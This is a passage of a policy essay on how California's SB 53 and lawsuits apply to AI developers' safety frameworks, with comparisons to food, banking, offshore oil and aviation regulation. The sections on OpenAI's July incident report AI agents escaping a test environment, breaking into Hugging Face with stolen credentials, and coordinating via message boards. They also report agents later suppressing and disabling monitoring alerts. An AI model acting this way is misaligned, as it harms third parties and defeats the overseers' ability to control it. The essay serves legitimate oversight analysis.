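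Meta's promises about safeguards were looser still. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Meta's framework gave examples, such as filtering misuse and releasing a model in stages, but didn't fix a set of measures for each level of risk. xAI had also loosened its commitments. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but xAI removed them from the final version of August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, whose scores on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

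The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) came out in December, just before SB 53 took effect. It gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C+ for their safety frameworks, and Meta and xAI a D+. In July 2026 the institute complained that even the fuller frameworks had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits.

GovAI had worried that other developers would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Five months later, those developers' frameworks are fuller, which is mildly reassuring, but a framework can easily become longer while its commitments become weaker.

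### Whether the law caused any of this

The clearest cases of weaker promises don't fit the theory that legal liability caused them. xAI removed its thresholds in August 2025, the month before Newsom signed SB 53. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he had been pushing for Anthropic's change for about a year, so he began before the California legislature added the words "comply with" to the bill. Anthropic dropped the pause pledge from its voluntary policy after it had moved its legal duties into a separate document. By then, a company mainly worried about penalties would have had less reason to weaken the voluntary text.

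The law could still have contributed. A company that doubts it would keep a pledge has more reason to delete the pledge once someone might try to enforce it, and neither Anthropic nor Karnofsky would have had much reason to mention that motive. But the reasons they gave, especially competition and ambiguous tests, are enough to explain the change.

The case that the law made frameworks more comprehensive is somewhat stronger. Five companies expanded theirs as American and European deadlines approached, and Anthropic wrote a document that covers risks missing from its voluntary policy. But developers were also releasing much more capable models during those months and might have expanded their frameworks anyway.

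A proper comparison would score the last framework each developer adopted before September 2025 and the developer's documents from a year or two later. SaferAI's fixed criteria would suit this well, provided someone scored both of Anthropic's documents. The comparison should also include developers that publish frameworks but fall below SB 53's thresholds. If only the covered companies changed, the law would be a more likely cause. The comparison would be imperfect, because smaller developers are usually further from the frontier and face different competition.

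The kinds of promises Larkfield drops would be better evidence of its motive. Competition gives it a reason to drop promises that take time or money to keep, such as a pause. Fear of liability gives it a reason to drop promises that are easy to prove broken, even if they take almost no time or money to keep. If Larkfield deleted the name of the executive who can stop a launch from its statutory framework but left it in a voluntary policy, competition would be a poor explanation for the deletion.

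Version 3.0 and later versions mostly fit the competition explanation. Anthropic gave up its most burdensome promise and kept or added many precise ones that are easier to keep, including a schedule for Risk Reports and a roughly annual outside review of whether it has followed its own procedures. But those promises are in the voluntary policy. If Anthropic left similar details out of its compliance framework, the reason could be fear of liability, or it could be that the voluntary policy had already been through more than two years of revision when Anthropic wrote the framework.

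New York's stricter requirement for detail takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will allow another comparison. If frameworks become more precise after that date, the wording of a law may affect what companies promise more than the existence of a penalty does.

It is harder to find out whether companies keep more of their promises. From 2028, the Illinois audits should show how well companies follow their statutory frameworks. But the public record for the voluntary years is largely what companies chose to disclose, such as Anthropic's list of lapses from 2024, so even a very good audit result would be difficult to credit to the law.

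## Whether a company can be held to its own framework

The first Illinois audits are more than a year away. Until then, the best evidence on whether anyone can enforce a company framework comes from two OpenAI controversies in 2026, one over a coding model it released in February and the other over a cyberattack by its AI agents in July. California sued over the cyberattack in November, but under two laws much older than SB 53.

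### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, about five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach High for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, in case the model deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken the law.

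OpenAI replied that its framework hadn't required the safeguards. In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, it said they were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had used the safety report to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

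The disagreement is about whether OpenAI's promise had one condition or two. Larkfield's promise has only one, High cyber capability, and the Midas Project thinks OpenAI's had the same single condition. A second condition makes a promise much easier to keep, because the company can skip the safeguards if either condition is unmet.

The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI answered that its tests and internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such ability. But it said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests. Under the EU's code, a company has to treat that kind of uncertainty as a reason against releasing a model. SB 53 has no such rule, so if OpenAI is right about the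 second condition, the attorney general would have to prove the model had an ability that nobody can measure reliably.

Disputes like this are likely whenever a company writes the rule it has to follow. When two companies negotiate a contract, each has a reason to object to wording that the other could exploit, and a court can ask what they both understood it to mean. OpenAI drafted the Preparedness Framework without negotiating it with anyone, judged whether the model met its conditions, and then explained what the text had meant. A court may interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 doesn't tell judges to do that, and OpenAI could argue that fining a company for breaking an unclear rule would be unfair.

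The timing of OpenAI's explanation also matters. The Midas Project said the company should have clarified the framework before releasing the model. OpenAI had nothing to amend if its safety report only explained the existing rule, but if the report changed the rule, the company had to publish a new version of its framework within SB 53's 30-day limit. A judge would have to decide which the report did before deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

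OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and Nolan reported no official finding when she returned to the dispute in July. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies. But a company's duty to follow its own plan is hard to enforce when people who have read the plan disagree about what it requires.

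### Whether OpenAI had to halt development

In July OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. AI agents running on these models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, reports that several AI safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached Critical, the highest level in the company's framework. OpenAI has promised to "halt further development" at that level until it has "specified" safeguards and security controls good enough for a Critical model.

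A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems by itself, or if it can plan and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Johnston said a plain reading suggested that the July models qualified, since they had operated independently over a weekend, tried different approaches and combined several unknown flaws. But he noted that the first condition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws used against Hugging Face may not have been serious enough.

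The second definition fits better, because a single attack can satisfy it. OpenAI could still dispute how well defended Hugging Face was, whether the strategy was new and how general the agents' instructions had been. When Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, OpenAI did not answer directly and said it would publish a technical report after a review. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this attack didn't meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how it works.

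The promise to halt may also be weaker than it sounds. Calvin read it as requiring OpenAI to implement the safeguards before continuing development. Taken literally, it only requires OpenAI to have "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so the company could resume development before building them.

The breach undermined OpenAI's defence from February. Models that attack another company for days without human direction seem to have long-range autonomy, so the framework would require the disputed safeguards even under OpenAI's reading of it. Johnston asked where those safeguards were. OpenAI might reply that they apply when it deploys a model internally on a large scale, and that running a test isn't deployment.

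OpenAI's framework has nonetheless affected what the company does. In August, OpenAI said that Astra, an upcoming model, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously, which is the danger the framework's Critical level describes. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. No court had ordered the pause, though OpenAI was by then under intense public scrutiny.

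SB 53 could penalise a broken promise to halt only if the promise was in the framework that OpenAI adopted to comply with the act. In February, Nolan treated the company's safety commitments as legally binding, but in July she called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. Both descriptions could be right, since a company can write a policy voluntarily and then use it as its statutory framework. But Anthropic has separate documents for its voluntary policy and its statutory framework, so a prosecutor can't assume that a company's best-known framework is the enforceable one.

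### Whether the breach was a critical safety incident

SB 53 may have required OpenAI to report the breach to the state, whatever its framework promised. The reporting duty applies to a "critical safety incident". The act defines four kinds, three of which apply only if someone was harmed.

The first kind of incident is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury. None of the published accounts of the July breach mentions an injury, so it doesn't seem to qualify. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later alleged that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. Even if the agents had copied an unreleased model's weights, that would not have qualified unless someone was hurt or killed.

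The second kind is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The breach resembles the events described in the act, because the models escaped their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But nobody has reported losses close to SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could argue that any harm, however small, counts once a model has escaped, but that argument seems strained because the size of the harm is part of the definition.

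The third category is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI has told the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Each of those episodes falls into this category only if it killed or injured someone.

The fourth doesn't require any harm. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. It excludes cases where this behaviour occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

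The July agents plainly subverted OpenAI's controls, but it is less clear that they deceived OpenAI. Exploiting a software flaw to leave a test environment does not necessarily involve misleading anyone. The agents also used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers, but that deceived Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the models collaborated through message boards without human involvement. If they chose those channels to hide from OpenAI's monitoring, the case that they deceived OpenAI would be much stronger.

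OpenAI could also point out that the breach happened during an evaluation. But that evaluation measured hacking ability, and the act excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. The increase in risk would probably be the easiest part to prove, because OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*.

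The breach was therefore arguably reportable under the fourth description and probably not under the others. A later discovery fits the fourth description better than the breach does. In October, OpenAI said that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI may have reported either event to the state as a precaution, but outsiders can't easily check because SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests.

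### The amendment OpenAI asked for

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the act to require developers to monitor models for "potential serious incidents" during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's definition of these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from bypassing a developer's internal controls.

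The amendment would address the gap the breach exposed by requiring developers to watch for break-ins by their models during testing, even if their frameworks never promised monitoring and nobody was hurt. On this point the law would replace company frameworks, because the state would choose the safeguard. Companies would still have a lot of freedom if the legislature required "monitoring" without saying how closely they had to watch or how quickly they had to respond to an alert.

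OpenAI's definition is also fairly narrow. In November four advocacy groups sued the leading AI developers, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several incidents involving AI agents. In one, an agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police, which could be done without bypassing any security or exposing any secrets. Unless California widened its definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect a break-in under the new monitoring rule and have no duty under SB 53 to report it to the state.

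Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control systems company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. Smaller competitors would need to spend more on safety staff, monitoring technology and internal committees. OpenAI made a similar argument against state rules in 2025, writing to Newsom that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". By August 2026 OpenAI was already paying for the safeguards, which it said had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a mandate would impose similar costs on its rivals.

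The strength of this objection depends on which companies the amendment would cover. A monitoring duty with the same revenue threshold as SB 53's framework duties would spare start-ups. If the legislature applied it to every frontier developer, Kimura's concern would be more serious, but the case for the rule would also be stronger, since an escaped model can do as much damage when a small company trained it. Kimura accepted that the rules could protect OpenAI from competition and still be necessary.

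### What California's lawsuit is based on

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the breach in September. At the start of October, he announced that he had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. On 16 November, he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws in its title. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 of the Civil Code lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, something harmful that affects a community or a considerable number of people. The title and introduction don't mention SB 53, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes only claims under the two older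 laws. Bonta is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which also suggests that he isn't relying on SB 53's penalties of up to $1 million.

SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. A business can violate the Unfair Competition Law by breaking another law, so a court could treat a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice. Bonta also had good reasons to prefer the older laws. To win a claim under SB 53 that OpenAI broke its framework, he would have to identify the binding document and prove what it meant. Even then, he could obtain only a fine under the act, whereas he wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

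Bonta's first claim is that OpenAI's public statements about safety were misleading. He says the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He alleges that it removed safeguards during training and experiments, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

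That last allegation is the closest the introduction comes to enforcing a company framework, but Bonta uses it as evidence that OpenAI misled people, not as a violation in itself. The policy's exact wording therefore matters less than in the Codex dispute, where OpenAI could argue that its promise had a second condition. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court asks whether a business practice is likely to deceive the public, and someone who has read about robust monitoring won't expect the company's most dangerous experiments to be exempt. The state doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. SB 53, by contrast, exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

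However, Bonta can only use this claim against a company that has made assurances. If Larkfield never told anybody that it monitored its tests, Bonta would find it much harder to show that the company had misled the public about them. A successful case could therefore give companies another reason to promise less.

The nuisance claim doesn't depend on promises, so OpenAI could lose on it even if it had followed its framework perfectly. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer or the internet, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. The court would have to decide how much monitoring and isolation a test needs, which SB 53 leaves to companies. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments.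 OpenAI had asked the legislature to require very similar measures three months earlier.

The money at stake depends on how the court counts violations. One maximum fine under SB 53 equals 400 penalties of $2,500. If the court counted each loss of control once for each defendant, 80 losses of control would cost OpenAI $400,000. Counting each misleading statement, or each customer who relied on one, could produce a far larger sum. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

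### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that all the major AI labs have found. He said that since the breach the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta have said their own systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. This could help OpenAI argue that it tested its models about as carefully as its competitors did, which might matter to a judge deciding whether its conduct was unreasonable. It doesn't help much against the claim about misleading statements, because if OpenAI promised close monitoring and didn't provide it, the promise was misleading whatever other companies did.

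No court has ruled on any of Bonta's allegations. The figure of over 80 losses of control comes from OpenAI's account to his office, and IBTimes UK cautions that these aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, while Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively. If Bonta is right, even a state with subpoena powers has struggled to find out what happened.

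California may also be able to enforce a binding agreement with OpenAI. Bonta signed it before clearing the company's corporate restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter that cites Politico's reporting. The agreement required security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. It differs from a company framework because the state helped negotiate it, and OpenAI presumably can't rewrite it alone.

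### Other requests for court-ordered safeguards

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026, the month before the breach. The suit is about ChatGPT, including the death of a 16-year-old who had talked extensively with it and the chatbot's alleged use by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. The ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The Attorney General wants a court to stop the practices, end what he calls a "dangerous public nuisance" and hold Altman personally liable.

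Florida's theory overlaps with California's, since it accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. But Florida can point to people who died. The most serious harm in California's case is still a possibility, so the court may find it harder to decide what the danger is and how much OpenAI should spend to prevent it. Florida's allegations are also untested. In October, responding to a group of state lawsuits over ChatGPT, OpenAI said it had built in protections for children and would keep improving them.

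A plaintiff in Hawaii has made the most direct attempt to have a court enforce a company's own statements. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he asks for a pause on OpenAI's products in Hawaii until the company adopts safety measures it has said are needed. These include restoring a commitment to spend 20% of its resources on alignment and safety research, and following the safety framework in its essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond". He also wants measures to protect Hawaii's cultural and natural resources.

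A court order requiring OpenAI to restore an abandoned commitment would be stricter than SB 53, which lets a company drop a commitment if it publishes the change and gives a reason. The order would make the commitment almost permanent, so the plaintiff would need a legal reason why OpenAI couldn't abandon it, such as a danger that only the original measure could prevent. The essay is also a poor basis for an order, because a judge has to tell a company exactly what to do and the essay only states general principles.

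The four groups that sued in November, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, go further and want a court to halt development by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They sued under the Unfair Competition Law, as Bonta did four days later, but they rely heavily on the companies' warnings about AI. Their complaint cites a filing in which Anthropic said the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If warnings like this became a basis for liability, companies would have a reason to tell the public less about the dangers they see.

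Unlike Bonta, the groups are private plaintiffs, who can sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they object to. A court could dismiss their case for lack of such a loss without considering whether frontier AI development is too dangerous to continue.

### What each legal route can reach

California's laws target different kinds of misconduct:

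| Legal route | What the plaintiff has to show | What it can miss | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's duty to follow the framework | The developer broke its statutory framework | Promises that are weak, vague or lawfully withdrawn | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53's duty to report incidents | The developer failed to report one of the four kinds of incident | Escapes that injure nobody and involve no deception | Up to $1 million per violation |
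| Unfair Competition Law, for misleading statements | The developer's statements were likely to deceive the public | Companies that say little about safety | A court order and $2,500 per violation |
| Public nuisance | The developer's conduct unreasonably endangers the community | Dangers that a court considers too speculative | A court order to end the danger |

Suppose Larkfield tests its new model with no monitoring, and the model breaks into another company's computers. If Larkfield promised monitoring in its statutory framework, the attorney general can sue under SB 53. If Larkfield claimed to do monitoring only in a blog post, he can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and perhaps under SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Larkfield never mentioned monitoring, he would probably have to argue that the test itself was unfair or a public nuisance.

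Only the last of the three arguments doesn't depend on what Larkfield chose to say, but it is the least predictable. Larkfield wouldn't know in advance how much monitoring the law required, and the public would have to wait for a judge to decide. In the OpenAI case, Bonta filed suit about four months after the attack, and the court has not yet ruled on whether OpenAI must change anything.

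## What other industries show about regulating through company safety plans

Governments required companies to write safety plans long before frontier AI models existed. Food processors, chemical plants, banks and oil companies have all had to do it, and some of these rules are old enough for researchers to have measured their effects. Scholars call this approach management-based regulation, in which the state requires a firm to plan for its own risks but doesn't prescribe the measures. California's SB 53 is a recent example.

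### When a law should require a plan

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. A technology-based rule tells the firm what to do, such as installing a particular filter. A performance-based rule sets a result, such as a limit on how much of a chemical workers may breathe in, and leaves the method to the firm. A management-based rule applies earlier, when the firm is planning, and requires it to identify its hazards, decide how to control them, train its staff and correct what goes wrong.

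Which kind works best depends on what the government can easily find out. If it can measure the result, it should usually regulate the result, because firms will then look for the cheapest way to achieve it. If it can't, but firms work in similar ways and their technology changes slowly, it can identify a good method once and require everyone to use it. Requiring a plan makes most sense when the government can do neither. In meat processing, for example, inspectors can't see or smell microbes, laboratory results may arrive after the meat has shipped, and plants differ widely.

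Frontier AI clearly has the measurement problem, since nobody can measure the chance that Larkfield's model will contribute to a catastrophe. It is less obvious that developers are too varied for a common method, since only about a dozen companies have published frameworks and they build similar products in similar ways. But their technology changes quickly, and Coglianese and Lazer count change over time as a kind of variety. Their theory still favours regulating frontier AI through company plans, though less strongly than it does for thousands of food-processing plants.

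A second part of the theory deals with incentives. Let C be what it costs a firm to make a plan, and M what the firm gains or loses by carrying the plan out. The firm doesn't know M until it has done the planning, so it decides whether to plan by comparing C with its expectation, E(M). What the law has to require depends on both:

| | Carrying out the plan benefits the firm (M > 0) | Carrying out the plan costs the firm money (M < 0) |
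|---|---|---|
| **Planning looks worthwhile (E(M) > C)** | Nothing | Carrying out the plan |
| **Planning doesn't look worthwhile (E(M) < C)** | Planning | Both |

Coglianese and Lazer think the bottom right cell is probably the most common. It is also the hardest for a regulator, who has to judge whether the firm planned seriously and whether it followed through.

Forcing firms to carry out their plans can also discourage planning. In Coglianese and Lazer's example, a firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change that saves it $1 million, so it will spend up to $100,000 on planning. If there is also a 10% chance that planning will reveal a change that helps the public but costs the firm $2 million, and the regulator would require that change, the expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000 and the firm is better off not planning. Larkfield could have the same reason to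 avoid a thorough test for hacking ability. A law that makes it act on bad results therefore also has to make it run the tests, and someone has to check their quality.

In 1982 the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation," which gives the regulator a larger role, and he later developed the idea with the legal scholar Ian Ayres. Each firm writes its own rules, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and the state can punish the firm for breaking them. SB 53 lets the state punish a company for breaking its own rules but doesn't require a regulator to approve those rules first.

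Approving safety plans is most useful when the law can't specify what a good plan looks like, or when firms have reason to treat planning as a formality. But it takes staff. Coglianese and Lazer point out that Canada approved fish processors' plans in advance, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had fewer resources, reviewed them only afterwards.

### Pollution, food and chemicals

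A Massachusetts law requires firms using large quantities of toxic chemicals to plan how they could use less. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but firms don't have to follow or publish it. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state reported that toxic chemical use fell by 41% and releases by 87% between 1990 and 1999, and partly credited the law. However, many other New England states also beat the national average without a comparable law, so the falls may have had other causes.

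Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, could better separate the effect of such laws from other changes because 14 states had adopted them. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, cite her study as evidence that states with planning laws achieved reductions in toxic air pollution. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which compares state programmes by their adoption dates and features, also finds strong evidence that the programmes can affect toxic releases. It warns that closer monitoring can make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

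This is fairly good evidence that requiring firms to write plans can change what they do, but pollution is a favourable case. A factory that wastes less of a chemical also buys less of it, so once the law has made firms write a plan, some will carry it out to save money. Safeguards X, by contrast, would mostly cost Larkfield money and delay its launch.

Food safety is closer to Larkfield's situation, because food companies also have to do things that are unprofitable. In the 1990s US regulators began to require a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A processor lists what could go wrong at each stage, picks the points where it can control each hazard, and sets a limit at each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. It then has to check that it stays within the limits, keep records and correct any lapses.

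At first, the FDA inspected each fish processor about once a year and examined one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most processors still had plans that didn't comply.

The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant, but they were trained to look at and smell carcasses. They could check whether a plant followed its plan, but not whether the plan was any good. Staff in the two largest inspection offices said they might need another five years to review all the plans in their areas. When the department examined 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant had not fully analysed its hazards.

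Food nevertheless seems to have become safer. Salmonella fell by roughly 10% to 60% in the department's samples, depending on the product, and illnesses from seven major bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These before-and-after comparisons don't prove that HACCP was responsible. The department had also set its own limits for Salmonella and E. coli and tested meat against them. This testing checked plants' results however good or bad their plans were, and it may explain some of the improvement.

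The chemical industry provides weaker evidence. After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators required firms handling dangerous chemicals to analyse what could go wrong and write procedures to prevent it. Damage claims in the industry fell by 40% between 1987 and 1997, but the workplace safety rule dates from 1992, halfway through that period.

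There is less research on regulating through company safety plans than the popularity of the method would suggest. Coglianese and Nash (2006) wrote that relatively few empirical studies existed.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking is the best test of what happens when a firm's own measurements determine how strict the rules it faces are. Regulators make banks fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Banks generally want to hold less capital than regulators want them to.

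Under the older rules, a German bank needed the same share of capital for nearly every unsecured corporate loan, however risky the borrower. An international agreement called Basel II, introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needed. This was supposed to make banks safer by requiring more capital for riskier loans, and it relied on the people who knew the borrowers best to estimate the risk.

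Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied the results in Germany. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their sample adopted the new approach, but those 45 made about half of the loans. These banks moved their loans over in batches as supervisors approved the model for each batch. For several years, therefore, a low estimate of risk reduced the capital a bank had to hold for some of its loans but not for others.

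Many firms had also borrowed from more than one bank, so the researchers could compare two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year when only one bank could save capital with a low estimate. The estimates should have been similar, since both banks were estimating the same thing.

Banks' estimates of default rates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected required capital than when they didn't. For a typical borrower, this gap cut required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. The estimates that affected capital were also lower than the actual default rates. If the rules had used the actual rates, banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

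Further findings suggest that this wasn't just bad luck during a recession. Banks charged higher interest on the loans covered by the new models, which suggests they knew these borrowers were riskier than the official estimates implied. The estimates were lowest where banks had the most to gain from a low number, for example at banks short of capital. The gap between capital requirements and actual losses was also larger under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

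Behn and colleagues don't accuse the banks of fraud. They found no sign that banks lowered their risk estimates for existing borrowers when a batch of loans moved to the new rules. The underestimates were worse for loans issued after the reform, which fits Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for hitting it. For example, a loan officer might stop recording unfavourable impressions of a borrower that would have raised the risk estimate.

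This is a reason to doubt that regulatory approval would fix company AI frameworks. German supervisors had approved these models. They required a bank to have used a model internally for at least three years, delayed approval if the results were unsatisfactory, and required annual validation afterwards. Similarly, an AI regulator could approve Larkfield's hacking test, and Larkfield's staff could then become a little less thorough about drawing out the model's abilities without changing the test.

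Regulators have since tried two remedies. The next international agreement, Basel III, limits how far a bank can reduce its capital by using its own models. European governments also created a central supervisor. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) found that this supervisor required banks to hold more capital against loans to the same firm than local supervisors did, and that local supervisors had favoured the larger banks. But the banks' models also became less informative under central supervision, so a regulator that is tougher on companies may learn less from them.

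### Piper Alpha and the safety case

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea, and killed 167 people. A public inquiry led by the Scottish judge Lord Cullen concluded that workers had started a pump without knowing that a colleague had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform had a written permit system to prevent this kind of mistake, but staff routinely failed to follow it. Government inspectors had visited not long before the disaster and missed the problem.

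Cullen's 1990 report recommended that the operator of every platform write a safety case, an argument, supported by evidence, that the operator has identified and controlled the major hazards. Under regulations adopted in 1992, a company could not operate a platform until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted its safety case, and then had to follow the procedures in it. The report also led the government to move responsibility for offshore safety to the HSE from the Department of Energy, which had a reason to keep oil flowing because it also oversaw production.

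The operator remains responsible for the platform's safety even after the HSE accepts the document, and inspectors keep checking whether the platform matches it. Under this standard, Larkfield would have to persuade a sceptical engineer before launch that its safeguards work, and the engineer could refuse.

Britain did not have another platform disaster on that scale in the following three decades. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because such disasters were already rare and the industry changed in other ways. The HSE could learn more from oil and gas leaks, most of which hurt nobody. Cullen recommended a database of these leaks so officials could see whether the events that lead to explosions were becoming more common.

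### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX case concerns who judges whether a company has met the rules. The US government sets detailed safety standards for aircraft, so Boeing could not set its own. But the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated much of the checking against those standards to the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the agency's behalf.

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the software and judged the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing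 had told the FAA about the test, although some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about it.

Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't fully understand the change. The FAA had the legal power to refuse certification but lacked the information that would have led it to do so. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the company employees who do certification work on its behalf.

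Delegation had a reasonable purpose, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than officials could. AI developers have the same advantage with their models. If Larkfield's safety committee decides whether a model has reached High, its members are in much the same position as Boeing's engineers, except that they don't even formally represent the government.

Feedback from the first accident also failed to prevent a second. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

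### How well frontier AI fits

Coglianese and Crum make the fullest argument for applying this method to AI. They think fixed rules, which they call "guardrails", can't work as the main form of regulation because AI has too many uses and changes too fast. They prefer a "leash", which would require a firm to identify possible harms, test for them, document what it did and monitor its AI after release. Regulators or outside auditors would check the firm's work.

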